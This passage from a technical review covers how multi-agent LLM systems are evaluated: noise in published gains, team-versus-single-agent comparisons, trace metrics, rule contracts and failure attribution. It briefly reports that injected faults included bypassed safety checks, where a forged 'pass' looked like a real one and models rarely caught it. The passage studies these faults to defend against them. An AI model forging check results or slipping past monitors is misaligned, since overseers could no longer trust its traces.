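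By this measure, neither design showed a benefit. Pull and intercept each recovered 28% of the 29 tasks that both had failed. Pull recovered 14%, compared with 29% without coordination, and intercept recovered 20%, compared with 34% without coordination. These differences aren't significant. The results differed on only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

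The measure leaves small samples because it discards every task that succeeds the first time. It also works best when something outside the coordination rules determines which cases count. In the retail test, coordination was inactive on the first attempt, so chance and task difficulty determined which cases counted. If the lender counted only applications to which the compliance agent objects, it may end up comparing the systems on different sets of cases. System A's compliance agent doesn't see the risk report and system B's reads a summary, so the two may object to different applications.

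### Why the noise doesn't refute published gains

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared their results with ten published gains from eight papers on agent coordination. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two equivalent set-ups, over both runs, was −2 to +12 points. Seven of the ten published gains were below that upper limit of 12 points, including 1.8 points for AgentVerse and about 6 for AutoGen, two frameworks for building agent teams. One gain was between 12 and 15 points, and two were above 15.

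This doesn't show that the seven gains were noise, because they come from other models and tasks, and one is a text-similarity score instead of a success rate. The noise also varies between settings. On 30 airline tasks, the three set-ups scored almost equally on the first attempt. On 30 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gaps ranged from 3 to 20 points. Noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a 6-point gain could be reliable on several thousand tasks but within the noise on a hundred. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present the list as a reason to measure noise on the same model and tasks, and say explicitly that it is not a verdict on the ten results.

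### Teams and single agents on matched budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, testing a single agent and four kinds of team with up to nine models on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. In independent teams, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In decentralized teams, the agents debate. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also let agents contact each other directly.

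All systems had the same tools and task prompts. They also had matched budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The matched budgets may not have covered all tokens. Centralized teams had almost the same average success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

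The table shows the average success rate of the single agents and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
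| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The 80.8% gain is a relative increase, from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. The smaller differences may be noise, especially on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

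The traces suggest why the extremes are so far apart. Crafting an item in PlanCraft may take three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could see both, and spent much of their budget on messages. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. A single agent had to work through these one at a time and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough.

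If Ao and colleagues are right, the financial gain isn't clearly an effect of coordination. The systems had equal access to tools, but a team that searches in parallel may collect more documents and so base its final answer on more information. A buyer can still count this as a benefit of the team, but a developer would want to know whether a single agent would do as well given the same documents.

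### The 45% threshold and error amplification

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room for improvement but coordination still adds overhead. This rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Workbench is an exception, since decentralized teams did better than single agents there even though the single agents already solved 62.9% of the tasks.

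The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The threshold comes from a regression interaction in which extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. This interaction isn't significant after correcting for the fact that all 260 results come from just six benchmarks. The effect that remains significant is that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which would be true even if coordination made no difference. Luck may also contribute to the pattern, because a single agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks will pass the threshold and also tend to beat the team.

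The regression is better at choosing between designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but those combinations came from the same six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also report how much each kind of team amplifies errors, with a single agent set to 1. The figures are 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralized and 17.2 for independent. They are estimates, based on the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time. A separate measure compares the failure rates directly. For independent teams, whose average success rate was 37.0%, it is

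$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} = \frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18$$

The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. It's also unclear what the 17.2 represents, since the paper reports no coordination failures in independent teams.

Kim and colleagues' independent teams probably did poorly more because of how the study combined their answers than because the agents worked separately. The study used no vote or average that could cancel out one agent's mistake. The ensemble in the market experiment also consisted of agents that never communicated, but it averaged their forecasts and came second of five at the lowest cost.

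### Controls for a fair comparison

The lender could use the following controls to find out whether its coordination rules improve decisions.

| Other explanation for a gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Model or prompts | Use the same model, settings and shared prompt text, and vary only the role instructions. |
| Information | Give every system the same files and tools. Also test a single agent that receives everything the team retrieved. |
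| Computation | Test each system at its natural cost and again on an equal budget, and report the cost both times. |
| Chance | Use the same applications for every system, repeat the runs, and run one system against itself to measure the noise. |
| Choice of results | Decide on the measures and comparisons in advance, and correct for the number of comparisons. |

Testing on both kinds of budget matters because natural cost shows the lender which system is worth buying, while an equal budget shows whether the coordination rules use computation well. A simple way to match the spending is to give the single agent several attempts and take a vote among its answers.

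Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that reliably detecting a 10-point gain on the retail tasks takes about 250 tasks if both systems try the same ones, and 388 per system if they don't. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,000 shared tasks, but the public retail set has only 114.

The lender should also report how often the systems disagree. Suppose system A decides 920 of 1,000 applications correctly and system B 900. If A alone is right on 25 applications and B alone on 5, the lead of 20 is convincing, because deciding those 30 disagreements by coin toss would typically produce a lead of only about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5$. If A alone is right on 100 and B alone on 80, the same lead could easily be luck, because coin tosses would typically produce a lead of about $\sqrt{180} \approx 13$.

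Even a convincing lead for system A would reflect only the combined effect of its rules. The two systems differ in their rules for timing, handoffs, decision authority and failure handling. To find the effect of each rule, the lender would have to start from system B and change one rule at a time. If the rules affect one another, for example because a binding objection helps only when compliance receives the full documents, the lender might need to test all 16 combinations of the four rules.

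## Scoring how agents worked together from their traces

The lender can learn from task success which coordination rules work better, but needs the traces to see what the agents did differently under them. "Trace quality" can mean how complete and trustworthy a record is, which matters most in an audit, or how well the agents worked together according to the record. The measures below score how well the agents worked together, assuming the record is accurate.

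### What the trace has to record

Zhang's graph of a run, called a typed event graph, has four parts:

$$G = (V, E, \ell_V, \ell_E)$$

$V$ is the set of events, such as messages, tool calls and decisions to start an agent. $E$ is the set of links between events that depend on each other. The label $\ell_V$ gives each event's agent, role and content, and $\ell_E$ gives each link's type, such as a message or a returned result. Zhang's file format also has fields for costs and training rewards. It can store a reference to a message instead of its text, so the lender could publish the structure and cost of its runs without revealing anyone's payslips, but outsiders couldn't check whether two messages meant the same thing.

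Here is a simplified trace of system A approving the 20,000-dollar loan.

| Event | Agent | Action | Follows from | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Opens the payslips | Start | 900 |
| 2 | Intake | Sends an income summary to risk | 1 | 200 |
| 3 | Intake | Sends the same summary to compliance | 1 | 200 |
| 4 | Risk | Queries the credit bureau and gets no answer | 2 | 300 |
| 5 | Risk | Queries it again and gets a report | 4 | 500 |
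| 6 | Compliance | Opens the payslips | 3 | 700 |
| 7 | Compliance | Opens the lending policy | 3 | 800 |
| 8 | Risk | Reports a 4% chance of default to approval | 5 | 200 |
| 9 | Compliance | Reports no objection to approval | 6, 7 | 200 |
| 10 | Approval | Approves the loan | 8, 9 | 1,000 |

Many developers record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for spans that call a model, run a tool, or create or invoke an agent, and for details such as the model, the agent and the token counts. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional because the text may be sensitive. In 2025 the conventions still had "development" status, so names could change between versions. A span can have only one parent, so developers have to add an extra link to show that the approval in event 10 depends on two reports.

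### Useful actions, overhead and repeated messages

Zhang proposes several measures that testers can calculate from such a trace, including these:

$$\text{useful-agent utilization} = \frac{\text{task-relevant actions by agents}}{\text{all actions by agents}}$$

$$\text{protocol overhead} = \frac{\text{tokens for orchestration, messages and tool management}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

$$\text{message redundancy} = \frac{\text{messages that duplicate another's meaning}}{\text{all messages between agents}}$$

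For the loan trace, they come out as follows.

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful-agent utilization | All actions except the failed query and the second reading of the payslips: 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Protocol overhead | The four messages: 800 of 5,000 tokens | 16% |
| Message redundancy | The repeated income summary: 1 of 4 messages | 25% |

Each result depends on the tester's judgment. Utilization is 90% if the second reading of the payslips counts as a useful check, and overhead is 22% if the failed query counts as tool management. The repeated summary wasn't wasteful, since the compliance agent hadn't seen it before. Redundancy falls from 25% to zero if a message counts as a duplicate only when the recipient already has its content. Zhang leaves the exact rules to each benchmark, so figures from two benchmarks may not be comparable.

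### The Unnecessary Path Ratio

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, avoid most of these judgments by using the correct answer. In their tests, several agents work on the same math problem and each gives its own answer. A program lists the paths along which information can flow between the agents. It counts a path as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer. The Unnecessary Path Ratio is the share of the other paths:

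$$\text{UPR} = 1 - \frac{|P_{\text{necessary}}|}{|P_{\text{all}}|}$$

Suppose the lender asked each of its four agents for a decision. The correct decision was to approve, but the intake and risk agents chose to refuse. The messages in the trace form six paths of two or more agents. Fewer than half of the agents were right on two of these paths, intake–risk and intake–risk–approval, so the ratio is 2/6, or 33%.

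But the intake–risk–approval path carried the 4% estimate, and the lender's rules don't allow a loan without an estimate. The ratio measures which agents were right, not whether their messages affected the result. It also requires a known answer, so the lender couldn't calculate it for new applications.

Lee and colleagues compared a fully connected team with teams whose communication links had been optimized by an algorithm. One such algorithm, AgentPrune, removes links that seem to have little effect, and another, G-Designer, learns which links to use. The table shows some results for two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

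| Benchmark and model | Team | Accuracy | UPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | Fully connected | 85.6% | 0.40 |
| | G-Designer | 87.4% | 0.08 |
| MultiArith, Qwen | Fully connected | 99.4% | 0.16 |
| | AgentPrune | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| MultiArith, Llama | Fully connected | 98.8% | 0.13 |
| | AgentPrune | 81.3% | 0.06 |
| MMLU, Llama | Fully connected | 52.8% | 0.66 |
| | G-Designer | 70.4% | 0.70 |
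| SVAMP, Qwen | Fully connected | 88.9% | 0.42 |
| | AgentPrune | 87.1% | 0.97 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize results like the first two pairs, where accuracy is similar but the ratios are very different. The next two pairs show that a lower ratio doesn't mean a better team. Oddly, the team answered 87% of the SVAMP questions correctly, even though fewer than half of the agents were right on 97% of the paths. Either the agent that wrote the final answer corrected the others, or the program failed to read many of their answers.

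The teams also included an agent whose job was to test the others by proposing wrong solutions. Its paths are more likely to count as unnecessary even when it does its job well.

### Relative Coordination Cost

*Silo-Bench*, in which each agent holds part of the data, measures the cost of coordination from results instead of traces. It compares the success rate (SR) of a team of $k$ agents with that of a single agent that receives all the data:

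$$\text{RCC} = 1 - \frac{\text{SR}(k)}{\text{SR}(1)}$$

A Relative Coordination Cost of zero means the team did as well as the single agent, and a negative value means the team did better. These are the results for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest and hardest groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Agents in the team | Single agent | Team | RCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial results, such as finding a maximum | 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% |
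| | 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33% |
| | 20 | 63.3% | 48.0% | 24% |
| | 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Reorganizing all the data, such as sorting | 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| | 10 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| | 20 | 43.3% | 7.0% | 84% |
| | 100 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent also does worse in the lower rows, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. On the easier tasks, a team of 100 scores 10 points below the single agent and has an RCC of 50%, while a team of two scores almost 15 points below it and has an RCC of 15%. RCC decreases as the team grows from 10 to 20 agents only because the single agent's score drops faster than the team's. Testers should therefore report both success rates beside the ratio.

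RCC is also unavailable when the data is too large or too confidential for one agent, and these are common reasons to use a team.

### Checking a trace against rules

A tester can also check whether a trace follows specific rules, such as "approval precedes payment". *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) calls such rules contracts. A program applies each contract to a single step or the whole trace, returns pass or fail, and identifies the first step that broke a rule. The paper gives three templates, which the lender could adapt as follows.

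| Template | Rule | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Verify before acting | A verification step must come within the last $h$ steps before any action with outside effects. | Compliance must report before the lender pays out the loan. |
| Least privilege | An agent may use only the tools and settings on its permitted list. | The intake agent can't issue a decision. |
| Progress | The amount of unfinished work must fall at least once in every $w$ steps, unless the run ends. | The risk agent can't query the credit bureau forever. |

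The framework can also block actions such as payments until a person approves them. This prevents violations that a check after the run would only detect.

Paduraru and colleagues report contract failures separately from task failures. For example, if a lender pays out a loan before anyone approves it and the applicant turns out to qualify, that is a contract failure even though the task succeeded.

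Rules about order can miss violations when agents work in parallel. For example, the approval agent may decide a second after the compliance report arrives, without having read it. With an event graph, the lender can set a stricter rule requiring a chain of links from the lending policy through the compliance report to the decision. The loan trace passes because event 7 leads to event 9, which leads to event 10. The rule would catch a compliance agent that never opened the policy, but not one that opened and misread it. Paduraru and colleagues' paper defines the framework but doesn't test it, so it's unclear how many real failures such contracts would catch.

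### Cooperation when one agent could finish alone

*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a test based on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. It gives the agents different abilities, so they have to cooperate to complete the task. Success therefore shows that they cooperated, but not how efficiently, or whether they would cooperate if they had a choice.

*Beyond Task Success* extended the test with kitchens in which either agent can complete the task alone, so testers can see whether cooperation makes the work more efficient.

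The researchers used the traces to measure how much the agents relied on each other's actions and to compare their requests with what happened afterward. For example, one agent might ask for a chopped onion, wait, and then chop one itself just before its partner delivers another. The task succeeds because the dish is finished, but the trace contains a late response and a redundant action.

Problems like these were common even in teams with high task success. Agents repeated work, responded late or ignored requests, and relied on a verifier to correct their actions. The results also depended strongly on which model played which role, so a model that works well with one partner may not work well with another. Helping the agents reason about their partner's information and goals improved some measures but didn't reliably solve the problems. The reliance on a verifier is probably the most worrying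 problem for a buyer, because the mistakes it corrected could affect the result in a product without one.

### When a pipeline costs less than a single call

A team can save money by giving some roles to a cheaper model. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, calculate when this saving exceeds the cost of dividing the work. Suppose a team writes $\alpha$ times as many tokens as a single call to a strong model. A cheap model writes a share $f$ of them, at $r$ times the strong model's price. If output tokens make up most of the cost, the team is cheaper when

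$$\alpha\,[(1-f) + f r] < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha(1-r)}$$

The team can't save money if $\alpha$ is $1/r$ or more, even if the cheap model does everything. For example, if the cheap model is half the price, a team that uses twice as many tokens can at best break even.

Zettl and Gosmar tested this on 135 programming tasks, with three runs per task in each of six set-ups, for a total of 2,430 runs. The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheap one was Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost one fortieth as much. The pipelines had a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The table compares the set-ups with a single Opus call, which solved the task in 94% of runs.

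| Set-up | Cost | Time | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with Opus in every role | 3.22× | 3.24× | −1.5 points (not significant) |
| Pipeline with Haiku as planner and reviewer | 1.27× | 2.60× | −8.1 points |
| Single Haiku call | 0.04× | 0.79× | −24.2 points |
| Haiku chooses which model gets each task | 0.18× | 1.00× | −22.5 points |

The sixth set-up was the Opus pipeline without the agents' message protocol. It cost almost the same as the version with the protocol. The protocol added only 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the running time. The extra cost came from dividing the work, because every role had to read the task again and write its own output. A measure of overhead that counts only message exchange would miss nearly all of this cost.

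The formula wrongly predicted that the mixed pipeline would save money. The Opus pipeline wrote 2.95 times as many tokens as a single call, which gives a threshold of 68%, and Haiku wrote 74% of the mixed pipeline's tokens. But the formula ignores input, which grew almost fivefold. Haiku also reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles, which raised $\alpha$ from 2.95 to 4.10 and the threshold to about 78%. Developers therefore have to measure $\alpha$ with the models the team will use.

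Choosing the right model for each task would have worked better than dividing the task. A perfect choice between the two single calls would have solved 94.3% of runs at half Opus's cost per solved task. But Haiku chose poorly, keeping too many hard tasks for itself.

These results probably don't apply to all work. The tasks were short and self-contained, and Opus solved nearly all of them alone, so a planner and reviewer had little to add. Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, where teams did much better than single agents, required a much wider search for information. The agents also ran on one computer. Handoffs would take longer over a network, but even a hundred times the delay would add only about two seconds to a pipeline that takes around twenty.

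### Repeated checks and short traces

Low redundancy isn't always good. In the loan trace, the compliance agent opened payslips that intake had already read. If intake had misread the income, this second reading might have been the only chance to notice the error. The check looks like waste on most applications, because intake reads the payslips correctly.

Lee and colleagues' other measure, the Information Diversity Score, has a similar problem. It rises as connected agents' responses become less similar, so it falls when two agents separately reach the same correct answer. With Llama on GSM8K, the team with the highest diversity score (0.52) answered 67.3% of questions correctly, while the fully connected team (0.33) answered 79.6% correctly.

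Counting checks isn't a good alternative, because agents in *Silo-Bench* took steps to verify their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not the runs succeeded. The lender would learn more by rerunning the same applications without the second reading, including some in which intake makes a mistake.

A short trace can likewise mean that the agents worked efficiently or that they left work undone. In *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that schedule jobs in a simulated factory, and varied only the coordination rules. In the centralized design, one agent assigns all the work. In the bidding design, units of the factory compete for it. In the "holonic" design, units can refuse work, and their area tries to reassign it before asking the central agent for help. The table shows GPT-5.4's averages in one of the two harnesses, for runs with ten jobs each.

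| Design | Simulated time at the end | Messages | Jobs finished | Messages per finished job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 78.2 | 118 | 9.8 | 12 |
| Bidding | 64.4 | 471 | 10.0 | 47 |
| Holonic | 25.9 | 90 | 2.8 | 32 |

The holonic design looks fastest and sends the fewest messages, but 93% of its runs stopped early with jobs unfinished. With Gemini 3 Flash, it finished nine jobs on average. Dividing messages by finished jobs partly corrects for the unfinished work, but the bidding design still looks wasteful by this measure, even though it finished every job and took less time than the centralized design.

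The lender would have the same problem with its own systems. When a report is missing, system A requests it again but system B continues without it, so some of B's traces would be shorter because B skipped work.

### Several valid paths

Scoring a trace by its similarity to one correct example penalizes agents that solve the task in another way. In a loan review, for example, the risk check can come before or after the compliance check. *CORE* instead describes each task as a set of valid sequences of tool calls. It scores how closely a run follows these sequences, and separately measures efficiency and the rate of harmful calls.

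*ForestBench* (2026) compares the graph of a team's collaboration with several reference graphs. The similarity to each is a weighted sum:

$$\text{sim} = 0.4\,s_{\text{node}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{edge}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{topo}}$$

The first two terms compare the graphs' roles and the links between those roles, and the third compares the graphs' sizes. Renaming an agent or changing the order of independent actions doesn't affect the score. Each reference also has a quality score based on its correctness, simplicity and token use.

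Both methods depend on having the right references. If a team finds a valid approach that nobody included, it may get a low score. *WebGraphEval* could help find more approaches. It merges thousands of runs from six web agents into graphs that show where their paths agree and diverge, though common paths aren't necessarily good ones. The lender could ask an expert to review successful runs that score poorly and add the valid ones to its references.

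## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A trace can show that agents worked badly together without showing which mistake caused the failure. If the lender's system approves a loan it should have refused, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong, and at which step, before changing anything. Researchers call finding that agent and step "failure attribution". A system's diagnosability is a measure of how often a person or program can do this from its traces.

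### The decisive error

Suppose the intake agent mistakes two months' pay for one and reports an income of $8,000 a month instead of $4,000. The risk agent uses this figure to calculate a 2% chance of default, and the approval agent approves a loan that the applicant can't afford. The approval is the visible error, but the approval agent acted reasonably on the reports it had. The mistake that needs fixing is the intake agent's misreading of the pay, several steps earlier.

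Many later studies use the definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps adapt. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the changed run, the mistake is decisive when

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

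If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a person or automated tool correctly identifies the agent that caused the failure. Step accuracy, the share in which they identify the exact step, is usually much lower because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

Benchmarks differ in how they assign blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed to. In system A, the compliance agent also opens the payslips. If checking the income is part of its job, compliance is at fault for the bad loan under their rule, while intake is at fault under the earliest-error rule. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, but accuracy scores based on the two rules aren't comparable.

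### Reading the log

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Of these, 126 are from algorithm-assembled teams and have up to ten steps each. The other 58 are from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and are mostly longer. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

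Zhang and colleagues tested three methods with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the third, it repeatedly chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake. The table shows the results when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
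|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare how all the agents behaved. Reading step by step was best for finding the step in long logs, though it used five times as many tokens. On short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages, each from a different method.

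*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Its 148 traces contain 1,987 spans. Annotators found 841 errors in 575 of these spans, nearly six per trace. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the category and the location right. Many of the errors, such as printing more text than the instructions allowed, didn't decide the result, so TRAIL measures how well a model finds errors more than how well it explains failures.

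### Stronger models and causal graphs

Newer models are much better at this task, even with the same simple methods. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, given the whole log, had a step accuracy of 46.4% on Who&When's short logs and 22.4% on the long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.8% and 35.7% for the same model on about half of the logs. The 35.7% is 10 correct answers out of 28, so the difference between the two papers on long logs could easily be luck.

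Bakish and colleagues then had the model build a causal graph before naming a step. The model groups the log into actions and links two actions if the later one reused the earlier one's work in a way related to the failure. A second stage starts at a suspicious action and follows the links backward. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. In the loan run, it would go from the approval to the 2% estimate and then to the misread payslip.

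Bakish and colleagues found that, with this method, Opus 5 named the right step in 55.2% of the short logs and the right agent in 71.2%. On the long logs, it named the right step in 29.3% and the right agent in 63.8%. They also report that 84% of its answers on short logs were within three steps of the right one, but a fixed guess can also do well on this measure. In a ten-step log, always naming step five is within three steps of the answer for seven of the ten possible steps.

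Some of the improvement came from better formatting of the log. When Bakish and colleagues just grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.8% for Opus 5 and from 20.6% to 48.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 seems to have had more trouble with the log's layout than with the reasoning.

Other researchers train a small program to find the step from a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracies 5.7 and 9.2 points above the best earlier methods tested on the two parts of Who&When. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple classifier could locate the error in 47.6% of short logs using the internal activity of a small Qwen model, whose own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The internal activity may therefore contain information that is missing from the model's answers.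 But a classifier trained on labeled failures can also learn where in a log the labeled step usually falls. *StepFinder* (2026), another trained method, favors early steps by design.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on the paper's own set of failed customer-service runs. This accuracy can be misleading. In most of these runs the agent gave up and no action made the failure unavoidable, so the label marks the point of giving up by convention. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

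They propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule that ignores the log's content:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

The simple rules used as baselines always name the first, middle or last step. If naming the last step is 88% accurate, a method with 90% accuracy gains only two points. The methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested did no better than such rules on give-up failures, but several published methods clearly outperformed them on other data.

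### Correcting a step and running again

A more direct way to test a suspected step is to correct it and see whether the run succeeds. Chen and colleagues tried this on their benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs from three systems. A diagnostician that could re-run suspected steps found the step that caused the failure in 73 runs, compared with 67 for one that could only read the traces.

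A second run may succeed by luck, even after a correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. If success is this unstable, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked.

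Their tool, SymTrace, removes part of this randomness. It records every response from a model or tool during the original run, then restarts the system. Until the suspected step, whenever an agent makes a call, SymTrace checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded response. At the suspected step, it applies the correction and lets the system continue with live calls. The lender could use this to correct the risk agent's estimate while keeping intake's report unchanged.

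Luan and colleagues compared this approach with common ways of repairing a failed run.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after the system reviews its own answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to the last step and intervene | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step and intervene | 1 | 3.7% |
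| Replay to a suspicious step and correct its symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

The self-review and the critic did no better than restarting without guidance, so most of their repairs were probably lucky. One unguided repair was clearly lucky. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but no attempt could get the weather data. The two methods with feedback correctly reported this and failed the task. The unguided attempt guessed 30% from general historical patterns and happened to match the accepted answer.

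The random-step result gives a rough idea of how much luck contributed to the best method. If 3.7% of failures can be repaired by intervening anywhere, luck might explain about a fifth of the 20.1%. This is only a rough estimate, because the best method differed both in where it intervened and in what guidance it gave. A stricter test would replay to the same suspicious step many times, with and without the correction:

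$$\text{repair effect} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{not corrected})$$

Both probabilities are for runs with the same recorded history up to that step. The repeats are necessary because SymTrace controls only what happened before the step. Without correction, replays reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. In 71% of cases, the suspected step came so early that the replay covered only two or three steps. When the replay covered at least nine steps, its advantage over a complete rerun was 26 percentage points, compared with 13 overall.

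### Faults in tools and connections

An agent system can also fail because a tool or connection breaks, even if no agent makes a mistake. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentChaosBench to test whether models can diagnose such faults. They ran five agent systems on five inputs each, once normally and once with each of ten faults, which gave 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones. The faults include failed or slow tools, corrupted responses, tasks sent to the wrong agent and bypassed safety checks. The diagnosing model receives one trace and must name the type of fault and the component where it occurred.

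| Diagnosing model | Right fault type | Right component | Both right | Normal runs recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 23% | 8% | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 27% | 15% | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.8% | 31% | 22% | 22 of 25 |

Localization looks easier than classification partly because the two columns cover different traces. The component scores leave out 25 traces in which an oversized response filled the model's context, because that fault has no labeled location. DeepSeek never identified this fault, even when allowed three guesses. Without those traces, its fault-type score rises to about 28%, close to its 31% for location.

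The larger models rarely raised false alarms, but they missed many faults. With three guesses, DeepSeek identified 24 of 25 tool failures, which leave an explicit error in the trace, but only one of 25 bypassed safety checks. A forged "pass" looks just like a real one in the trace unless the reader knows that the check should have failed. DeepSeek also identified only two of 25 loops, although each contains at least three identical calls, which a short program could count. The lender would probably do better to use simple rules for such faults and the language model for the rest.

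Comparing a run with a normal run of the same task makes some faults easier to identify. Given a normal run, Qwen3-14B identified oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often, but it still couldn't recognize bypassed safety checks.

### Failures with several causes

Naming one agent and one step assumes that each failure has a single cause, and experts often disagree on what it is. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

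Luan and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of failures, and at least two did in 95.9%. But Luan and colleagues trained their annotators on shared guidelines and asked for the earliest step that a developer could act on, whereas In and colleagues asked for all the harmful steps and gave no guidance on what a correct run looks like. A clear rule helps annotators agree on which step to name, but it doesn't remove the failure's other causes.

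Instead of one correct answer, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare a model's ranking with this one. They use a measure called nDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

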